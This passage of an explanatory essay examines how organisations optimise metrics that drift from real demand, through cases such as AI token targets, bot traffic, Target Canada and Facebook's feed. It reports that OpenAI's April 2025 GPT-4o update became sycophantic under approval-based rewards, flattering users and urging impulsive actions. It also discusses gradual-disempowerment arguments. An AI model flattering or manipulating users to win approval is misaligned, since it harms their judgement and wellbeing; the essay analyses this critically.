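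Most of the evidence of waste comes from unnamed employees, and none of it measures what share of the tokens was wasted. Some heavy users were probably doing valuable work. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens but was five to ten times as productive. Bosworth also told staff in an April memo that token usage alone does not measure impact, according to The State of AI. By June, Meta was planning budgets and limits on token spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). But people who are close to a limit may avoid AI even where it would help.

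The same tokens can mislead outsiders. AI companies cite token volumes as evidence of demand for their products, and Google said in 2025 that its models processed more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. The tokens Meta's staff used in 30 days equal nearly 5% of that monthly total. An investor who sees such volumes rise can't tell how much of the rise comes from useful work.

### Traffic and orders without people behind them

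Machines also produce much of what looks like public interest on the web. In June 2026, the network company Cloudflare classed 57.5% of requests for web pages as automated, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for letting websites set terms for automated visitors. The security company Imperva put the automated share at just over 53% for 2025, but its figure includes requests that programs send to one another, so the two figures don't form a trend. Both companies sell protection against bots, and Cloudflare's figure depends on its own classification, but it does describe traffic that Cloudflare handled, drawn from millions of customer websites.

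Much of this traffic comes from crawlers collecting text to train AI models. PPC Land reports that bots made 57.4% of page requests in the week to 5 June. It also gives shares of 50.6% for training crawlers and 10.7% for search crawlers. These add up to more than 57.4%, so they are probably shares of bot traffic, which would mean training crawlers made about 29% of all page requests.

Automated visits can reflect real demand, but counting them can overstate it. If someone asks an assistant to compare hotels and it opens 40 pages, all 40 requests come from one person looking for one hotel. The ratio of page requests to visitors also varies widely. For one week in June 2025, *terms.txt* gives about 70,900 pages requested by Anthropic's crawlers for each visitor Anthropic sent to a website, compared with about five for conventional search. A year later, Anthropic's ratio fell from about 4,600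 to below 2,000 within weeks as the company split its traffic among crawlers with different purposes. A publisher who measured readers' interest by page requests would have seen that measure change for reasons unrelated to readers.

Automated visits can almost completely hide a small website's human audience. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) examines 20 days of server logs from the Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, which tests water quality. It estimates that 80% to 95% of the traffic came from AI bots and crawlers, which a standard statistics tool couldn't separate from people. By that estimate, people made 5% to 20% of the requests, a fourfold range in the size of the human audience. If a site gets 9,000 requests from bots and 1,000 from people, and the bot requests double, its traffic rises by 90% with no new readers.

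Filters remove only some bots. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites a test in which researchers built a website for the purpose and bought visits to it from 20 bot services, so they knew the visits were fake. Between 45% and 53% of these visits evaded detection. A better method cut evasion by nearly half, which still leaves about a quarter undetected. These services sell visits that are meant to look human, so the rates don't apply to crawlers that identify themselves.

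On shopping sites, sellers can fake demand by paying people to order their products and then refunding the orders. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *E-Commerce Reputation Manipulation*, infiltrated five underground markets for such orders and collected data daily for two months. They found more than 11,000 sellers posting at least 219,165 fake-purchase tasks, and only 2.2% of these sellers received a penalty. The study is old and doesn't show what share of all orders were fake, but it relies on observed tasks rather than a vendor's extrapolation.

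Fake orders can also make replenishment software overstock. If a shop has 100 real orders a week for a lamp and 40 fake ones, the software will stock 140. Counting only payments that the seller hasn't refunded after 30 days would exclude many of the fakes, but the forecast would react a month late to a real rise in demand.

### What protection costs

The most direct protection is to keep at least one signal out of both training and the choice between versions. The company then gives up whatever improvement that signal could have brought, which is greater the better the signal is. Splitting survey answers at random, half for training and half for checking, avoids only part of the problem because both halves answer the same question. Software that has learned to please people an hour after delivery will do well on both. The grocer could train on that question and check with a different one,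 such as asking other customers a week later what they did with the item. The engineers shouldn't see individual answers to the second question, or they may start tuning the software to it by hand.

Fresh random samples stop a system from adapting to particular cases, but they cost money each time and make trends noisier than a fixed set of cases does. Using both can show whether scores on the fixed set still reflect performance on new cases. Suppose the latest version of a support bot solves 80% of the 500 recorded problems in its fixed set but only 70% of 200 new ones. The 10-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points. The new problems may be harder, so the company should also test a version from before it began using the fixed set. If that version does equally well on both sets, the company has probably tuned the latest one to the fixed set, perhaps without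 meaning to.

Someone who isn't judged on the target metric should control the demand signal. At a company with an AI adoption target, for example, the team responsible for adoption shouldn't decide which AI use counts as valuable. A finance department whose managers are responsible for cutting costs would have the opposite bias. Someone outside the team is also slower and knows less about the work, so they may mistake an unusual but useful project for waste.

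For AI use, that owner could pick 200 tokens at random from a month's total and read the sessions they came from. Sessions will then appear in proportion to the tokens they used. If 50 of the 200 tokens came from pointless sessions, about 25% of the month's tokens were wasted, give or take 6 percentage points. Reading employees' sessions intrudes on their privacy, and people may start writing prompts that look more useful than they are. More simply, Shopify renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard", and its head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are building. Orosz considers this a success, but the evidence is mainly Shopify's own account.

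A company can check that survey respondents are people by requiring an account with a payment history, telephoning a sample of them or asking for identification, but each of these checks excludes some real people, particularly new customers and those who value their privacy. If 30% of responses are fake and a check removes all of them but also drives away half of the dissatisfied customers, the result may be no closer to the truth. It is often better to choose whom to ask from a list of known customers, since a bot can't volunteer for that survey. An AI assistant could still answer for a customer, so a few telephone calls remain useful.

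Finally, a company can set a retirement date for each signal before putting it into use. Without a date, people will tend to defend a signal that makes them look good and drop one that doesn't. Retiring a signal breaks the historical series, so the company should run the old and new signals side by side for a few months. The replacement may be no harder to game. Amazon now uses a measure it calls "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This is closer to the company's goal than a token count, but someone must decide which code is useful, and engineers could improve their figures by dividing their work into smaller deployments.

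### Acting on a signal without spoiling it

A signal that nobody acts on is useless, but each decision based on it gives someone a reason to influence it. Amazon's engineering leaders acknowledged this dilemma in a memo that the company published on 27 October 2026, calling token usage, tool adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" metrics. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the leaders also said these metrics had correlated well with the results that matter. Long-term results arrive late and are hard to attribute, so the leaders considered it appropriate to use the metrics, with care, when engineers think about their careers.

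The correlation is weaker support than it seems, because good engineers may both take up new tools sooner and deliver more. In that case, making other engineers use more tokens won't make them better. The correlation may also weaken now that engineers have read that usage affects their careers. The memo sensibly advises managers to check whether usage by the heaviest-using 10% of teams is producing matching gains in delivery. It also lets engineers report that AI doesn't help with their work, which it calls "a finding, not a failing". That gives them an honest alternative to inflating their numbers, provided their managers accept such reports.

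How much a signal overstates demand depends on how a company uses it. When the grocer picked the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions, the winning score was about four points too high. If it instead rejected only versions that scored below 70% and chose among the rest on other grounds, nearly all of them would pass, and their average score would be less than a tenth of a point too high. The survey would stay accurate, but it would no longer help the grocer find the best version.

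Such a rule also needs a limit on attempts. A version that really satisfies 66% of customers has about a 5% chance of reaching 70% by luck. A team that makes trivial changes and resubmits it 20 times has about a 60% chance of passing at least once. The grocer could require a reason for each resubmission and reserve a second survey for occasional checks on versions that passed. These measures delay the loss of information but don't prevent it, because any rule that affects decisions gives people a target to optimise for.

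### The long-run argument

Two influential essays argue that this could happen to whole societies. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. For example, one can test many ways to persuade someone to vote for a candidate. It is much harder to test ways to help that person work out whether they should, because no quick measurement reveals success. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

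Christiano expects people to notice the resulting failures at first and to correct the measures. For instance, police judged by reported crime might suppress complaints until someone adds a survey of victims. But as the systems grow more complicated, people can no longer design the corrections by reasoning alone and have to find those by trial and error too, which requires another measurable goal. Easily measured goals eventually steer society more than human intentions do, and people may never all agree that things have gone wrong, since reported wealth and satisfaction may still be rising.

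*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do the work, earn the income and provide the security, institutions have less reason to respond to people. The economy, the state and culture also affect one another, so if people lose influence over one, they can lose influence over the others. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys its owner.

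Sales can become a poor signal of what people want when AI systems also buy things. In a hypothetical economy, people at first spend $70 and AI systems spend $30. Later, people spend $80 and AI systems spend $320. Total sales have quadrupled, but only $10 of the extra $300 came from people. A company that follows sales growth will direct nearly all its new effort towards AI systems.

One objection is that machine purchases may still serve people. A bakery buys flour because its customers want bread, and statisticians already separate such purchases from what households consume. If AI systems buy from each other to produce things people want, a falling human share of transactions is harmless. In the invented economy, people also spend 14% more than before. Machine spending is harmful when it no longer leads to anything people want, but such spending can't be identified from sales figures alone.

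People may also keep control through ownership. Someone who owns shares in automated companies can still spend and vote without a job, and AI systems that faithfully serve their owners would act on that person's wishes. This answers much of the economic argument if ownership is widespread. It is less reassuring for people who own little, and it relies on governments to protect property and votes even when they no longer need those people's labour or taxes.

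AI could also make hard things easier to measure. A chat assistant could interview thousands of people in depth about what they wanted from a service, which was once far too expensive. This would narrow Christiano's gap, as long as the companies being evaluated didn't also tune the interviewer.

Tokenmaxxing supports the first part of Christiano's argument, because people quickly began optimising for the metric. It counts somewhat against the second, because Amazon and Meta changed course within months. The token bill gave them an independent signal, and they were paying for the waste they had encouraged. Correction is less likely when the losses fall on people who can't change the system, or when nobody adds them up. Neither essay estimates how fast its predicted decline would happen, and a few months at a few companies are too little evidence to show whether larger corrections will work.

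To track the process directly in the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of output that comes from AI, separately from human labour and other capital, and the share of important company decisions and spending that AI systems control. The second is hard to measure because a manager may formally approve every decision while accepting whatever the software recommends. A company could test this by withholding the recommendation in a random sample of cases and seeing whether managers decide differently. If they do, the software influences their decisions, though that may be because its advice is good.

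In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects on individuals by searching 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for any that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects, so an assistant tuned to raise approval could drift towards such conversations. The researchers judged transcripts and did not follow up with users, so they measured the potential for harm rather than how many people were harmed.

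## Why organisations miss or overrule the gap

A company can have enough evidence of a gap and still leave its system unchanged. In some companies, nobody who could act sees the gap, because the target metric is the only figure that reaches them. In others, someone sees it but can't persuade the decision-makers. Or the decision-makers understand the gap and accept it, because closing it would mean giving up something they value more. Better measurement helps when decision-makers can't see the gap, but does little once they have seen the results and decided.

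### Empty shelves at Target Canada

The American retailer Target opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013 and filed for creditor protection there in January 2015. Castaldo's *The Last Days of Target* describes how the Canadian head office came to believe that the shelves were fuller than they were. Young business analysts there helped keep products flowing to the stores, and the company judged them by the percentage of their products in stock. When the percentage was low, a vice-president phoned to demand an explanation. The replenishment software had a function that sent the distribution centres an order for more of a product when a store ran out. Some analysts turned this function off because the software then stopped reporting the missing items as out of stock.

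Suppose an analyst looks after 200 products and 50 are missing from the shelves, so the true in-stock rate is 75%. The analyst turns the function off for 40 of the missing products. If the software drops those 40 from the count, it reports 150 of 160 products in stock, or 94%. If it counts them as present, it reports 190 of 200, or 95%.

Turning the function off also made the shortage worse, because the stores no longer automatically received more of those products.

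Head office missed a gap that shoppers and store staff could see. Shoppers complained on Facebook soon after the first stores opened, and store staff phoned angrily to ask why they had no products when the software showed them in stock. These were independent signals, but head office could explain them in many other ways. Investigators had estimated in 2012 that only about 30% of the information in its main product database was accurate, compared with 98% to 99% in the United States. The distribution centres were so full that lorries waited outside to unload. With so many known faults, a report of an empty shelf gave nobody a particular reason to suspect the in-stock figure.

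In 2014, under a new president, Mark Schindele, a small group of employees discovered that analysts had been turning the function off. Schindele ordered staff to activate it fully, which revealed how low the in-stock percentages really were. A team then built a tool that recorded when the function was on or off and checked whether there was a legitimate reason for turning it off, such as the product being seasonal. For some products, the company took the controls away from the analysts.

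This account is based largely on interviews with close to 30 former employees, who spoke anonymously a year after the bankruptcy filing. Target declined to comment on specific issues. Two people involved in the discovery acknowledged that some of the switching off may have been human error, since the software was new to everyone. Fortune (2015) separately reported supply-chain problems and empty shelves, which supports the background but not the claim about the analysts.

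Target Canada had opened too many stores too quickly, based on wildly optimistic sales forecasts, and the analysts did not cause its failure. Exposing the gap had helped to get the shelves much better stocked by the end of 2014, but it did not bring back shoppers who had gone elsewhere. When Target's new chief executive toured stores in January 2015, he was troubled by how few customers there were.

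At Target Canada, two senior employees also expressed strong doubts about the timetable at a meeting a month before the opening, but neither proposed a delay. The company had already paid $1.8 billion for leases on the stores. A former employee told Castaldo that nobody wanted to be the one to call it a disaster.

### The GPT-4o update

People at OpenAI noticed a problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, before it launched, but they were overruled. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

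OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

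A small change in the weights given to different signals can be enough to push a model towards flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

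Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said that the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on their impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

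The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had used thumbs-up data as part of both training and evaluation, so a model that had learned to win approval in training would also do well in the test. Only the testers provided evidence that did not depend on that data.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which gives a clearer account of the decision. Four employees said that A/B testers preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found this version too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

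OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem in a chat channel but never recorded it as a formal finding. Whether testers named the problem matters because a vague report that a model feels off is much easier to overrule than a specific one that it flatters people.

The return rate can also mislead. It usually deserves some trust because coming back to a product is more deliberate than clicking, but here people came back more often to a model that flattered them. By April 2025 the return rate had become an important measure of success at OpenAI, so it was no longer an independent check. A spokesperson defended it on the grounds that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, which is often true. But in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who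 used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study found a correlation, and lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more.

Users began complaining publicly as soon as the update came out, and within two days OpenAI decided to withdraw it. But it went back to a late-March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because it had improved on earlier ones in mathematics, science and coding.

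### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to test for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously and announce even small updates. It also committed to blocking launches when proxy measurements or testers' judgement indicated behaviour problems, even if A/B tests looked good.

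OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies from GPT-5 were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the offline result partly shows how well the model learned its target. The figures from live use are better evidence because they come from a random sample of real replies, although OpenAI did the scoring.

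By the time of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had also added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who show signs of delusion or mania. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites one outside study in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and another in which GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. OpenAI may also have become more open about small updates. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* describes one that OpenAI announced publicly and said reduced sycophancy.

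The commitment to block launches was tested in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update to ChatGPT, reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol complied with safety policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI launched the new model anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

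OpenAI had better grounds for this decision than for the one in April 2025. The live experiment checked for bad replies as well as approval, and the simulated conversations are deliberately difficult. But a live test can easily miss a rare problem. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about self-harm and the test covers 300,000 conversations. About 30 will be about self-harm, so tripling the failure rate from 3.3% to 9.9% would raise the expected number of failures only from one to three. OpenAI had said it would let a worrying proxy outweigh good results from users, but in this case it gave more weight to the user results.

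It is hardest to check whether OpenAI now gives more weight to long-term satisfaction, because it doesn't publish the weightings it uses. The pressure to raise usage continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

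*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman told staff in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. He reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on these signals. Some staff had earlier warned that overusing them could make a model unsafe, according to a passage from the article quoted on a personal website.

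Many people wanted GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash, and withdrew it in February 2026. One user credited it with talking him out of suicide, while 13 lawsuits blamed ChatGPT for suicides, breakdowns and other harm. These allegations and testimonials don't show how common either experience was, but they do show why approval was a poor basis for judging whether the model served people well.

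### Facebook's news feed

Facebook's executives had evidence of the gap between its metrics and what people wanted. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, so the company was accepting a fall in time spent to raise another metric that it considered closer to what people valued.

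Facebook's new metric gave points for likes, comments and reshares. The company's researchers later found that it rewarded outrage, because angry posts attract comments and reshares, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents. Staff proposed removing the part of the formula that favoured posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing. Facebook did this for health and civic topics, but according to an internal note from April 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change widely if it meant a material loss of interactions. Facebook replied that any ranking formula can promote some objectionable posts, and that it had a team working to reduce them.

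A second dispute involved a user survey. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. The company trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and moved those posts lower in the feed. In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched that metric, which the company calls sessions.

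According to an internal summary, the results were good apart from a fall in sessions, and that fall was the reason for trying something else. The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. People saw more objectionable posts than in the first test, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had spoken to the reporters had no authority over such decisions. His reply leaves open how much weight sessions had, since a factor can be decisive without being the only one.

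The executives had a respectable case. To call a post bad for the world is to judge its effects on everyone, and a person who makes that judgement may still want to read the post. A fall in sessions may also mean that a change has made the product worse for people, as Bing's experimenters assumed.

But the reports don't show that anyone worked out whether this had happened. People might have visited less because the feed was duller, or because fewer posts provoked them into returning to an argument. A follow-up survey of the people in the test could have helped separate these explanations. A longer test might also have produced a different result, as it did when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos.

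The choice also included an unstated judgement about how many sessions to give up to reduce views of bad posts. In an invented example, strong demotion cuts views of bad posts by 30% and sessions by 0.3%, while weak demotion cuts those views by 10% and has no measurable effect on sessions. An executive who chooses weak demotion has decided that the further cut of 20 percentage points isn't worth losing 0.3% of sessions. That decision may be defensible, but it is easier to judge when someone writes it down.

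Several Facebook employees said they often had to show that a proposed fix would not reduce growth. If people who propose ways to increase sessions don't have to show that their changes won't spread more harmful posts, the feed will tend to get worse even if each decision looks reasonable.

### Why people stop looking past the number

One possible cause is surrogation, or mistaking a measure for the thing it stands for. Choi, Hecht and Tayler tested this in *Lost in Translation* (2012). Participants acted as managers of a company with a strategy and measures meant to represent it. They tended to choose what scored best on the measures, even when this worked against the strategy. Tying pay to a single measure strengthened the tendency, but this effect was weaker when pay depended on several measures.

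People who chase a measure for money may know that it isn't the real goal, so the researchers also removed the incentive in one case, and in another changed it so that maximising the measure meant giving up pay. The tendency persisted in both cases, which suggests that some participants had come to see the measure as the goal. Black, Meservy and colleagues later found, in *Surrogation Fundamentals*, that this can occur even when nobody's pay depends on the measure. People may also chase a number because they fear their managers are watching it, as in tokenmaxxing.

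These experiments used simplified decisions, so they show that surrogation can happen but not how often it explains failures in real companies. Target's analysts seem to have known that the shelves were empty and to have wanted to avoid trouble. Surrogation would better explain the behaviour of a vice-president who called about every low percentage and never visited a store. The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders mistook users' approval for benefit to users, or knew the difference and wanted the growth.

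A model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom shows how a measure can mislead an organisation without confusing anyone. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. A simple case has two tasks and a bonus for the measured one:

pay = salary + bonus × measured hours

personal cost of working = a function of (measured hours + unmeasured hours)

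The worker's burden depends only on total hours, so moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns a bonus without adding to that burden. Any bonus, however small, therefore leads the worker to put all their effort into the measured task.

Suppose an analyst on a fixed salary willingly works 40 hours a week and splits them as the employer asks, spending 20 on keeping products in stock and 20 on correcting product data. The employer then starts paying a bonus for keeping products in stock. The analyst now works 44 hours, all on stock, and the data go uncorrected. If the company needs both tasks done, it would do better to pay no bonus, even if it can measure the stock work perfectly. A more accurate target metric would therefore not solve the problem.

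The model gives such a stark result because it treats hours on the two tasks as interchangeable. In practice, many people would keep correcting the data for a while because they have professional standards. A bonus for full shelves may also lead the analyst to correct more data, if accurate data make it easier to keep shelves full.

### Evidence that arrives late or in another department

Even well-meaning people can't act on evidence they never see. In early 2025, before the GPT-4o update, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. But OpenAI's investigations team was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of psychological distress. The company also had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the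 launch approval process.

Target Canada's merchandising staff watched stock records while store staff watched the shelves. A former employee also told Castaldo that Target expected goods to arrive at its distribution centres on the delivery date, while some of its largest suppliers took it as the day to send them. Target's records therefore showed goods as late when the suppliers' records showed them as on time. Other former employees say this mix-up had little effect. At Commonwealth Bank, according to the union, staff could see calls rising while managers relied on the number of calls the bot had saved.

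Delay is a further problem, because the person who benefits from a decision may have moved on before the harm appears. Suppose a manager launches a feature in October that raises usage by 2% at once and drives away 3% of customers over the following year. The manager's December review records a success, and a successor has to explain the lost customers. Zillow faced a similar but shorter delay, because it learned what its homes would sell for only months after buying them.

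### The case for keeping targets

Between 2001 and 2005 the government gave English hospitals and ambulance services star ratings that depended heavily on a few targets, and the managers of those that failed risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the gaming that followed. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just before the limit. Ambulances also waited outside busy emergency departments so that the hospital's four-hour clock would not start.

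In the worst case they report, Bristol Eye Hospital met a target for new patients' waiting times by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. The hospital's own incident records suggested that at least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. This shift of effort away from unmeasured work is very close to what Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts.

Yet the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to only 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, so gaming may explain part of the fall. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which did not have the same regime, and found that the targets reduced waits for planned treatment without apparent harm to other aspects of care.

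*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimates that the four-hour emergency target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%, although doctors also admitted more patients to hospital. A hospital can adjust a recorded waiting time much more easily than a death, so the fall in mortality is strong evidence that the target improved more than the recorded waiting times. The estimates rely on predicting what would have happened without the target, so they are less certain than those from a randomised trial would be.

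Removing a metric also leaves decisions to human judgement, which has a poor record. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people with those of a formula or fixed rule. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies. The experts were making repeated predictions with known outcomes, a task that suits a formula and differs from noticing a new kind of fault, as OpenAI's testers did. Still, no public record shows how often those testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

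### What organisations can change

The easiest remedy is to show when someone removes cases from a metric. Target Canada's tool did this by recording each time someone turned off the replenishment function. A company can similarly report how many tickets, products or customers its metric leaves out, and why. A rise in the in-stock rate from 75% to 94% is much less impressive if the number of products counted has fallen from 200 to 160. These records cover only the kinds of exclusion that someone thought to track, so senior managers should also choose a few stores to visit, or conversations to read, at random.

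Under Holmström and Milgrom's model, a company may do better to weaken bonuses, or to give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. It could reward one group for keeping products in stock and pay another a fixed salary to check the data and the shelves. The second group would then gain nothing by neglecting its checks to keep products in stock. But the two groups may stop talking to each other, so evidence may not reach the department that needs it.

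Laboratory experiments support two remedies for surrogation besides paying people on several measures. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers who helped to select a strategy were less inclined to confuse it with its measures. Taking part only in the discussion did not have the same effect. Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, found that people distorted their decisions less when they could explain them in words. Both remedies are easy to try, but a company whose managers already know that the metric is wrong will probably gain little from them.

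When organisations overrule testers' warnings, the difficulty is deciding how much weight to give the testers' unease. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates are harmful in a way that the standard tests miss. Testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5, but also about 19 of the 95 good ones. If the company cancels every update that makes testers uneasy, it stops 4 harmful updates but loses 19 good ones. If it ignores their unease, it launches all 5 harmful ones.

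A better rule is to delay a launch when someone is uneasy about it, until someone has turned that unease into a specific question and tested it. If each delay lasts a week and the tests are accurate, the company stops the 4 bad updates, with a total of 23 weeks' delay across 100 updates. OpenAI could have done this in April 2025, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The company should also record every warning and what happened afterwards, to learn whose unease justifies a delay.

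None of this helps much when decision-makers already accept the gap. They can at least commit in writing, before a test, to how large a loss in the target metric they would tolerate for a given improvement in the demand signal. Facebook's executives could have decided in advance how many sessions they would give up to halve the views of posts that users called bad for the world. They could still have chosen growth, but only openly, and staff would have known which proposals were worth developing.

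Even a company that honestly puts a price on harm may set it far too low when the people harmed are neither customers nor staff, because the company doesn't bear the cost. Pressure then has to come from regulators, courts and journalists, who usually learn of the problem late. Public complaints about a flattering model led OpenAI to act within two days, after testers' warnings had failed to. Those complaints were possible because flattery is easy to see in a screenshot, whereas no single user can see that a feed shows everyone slightly more harmful posts than it needs to.
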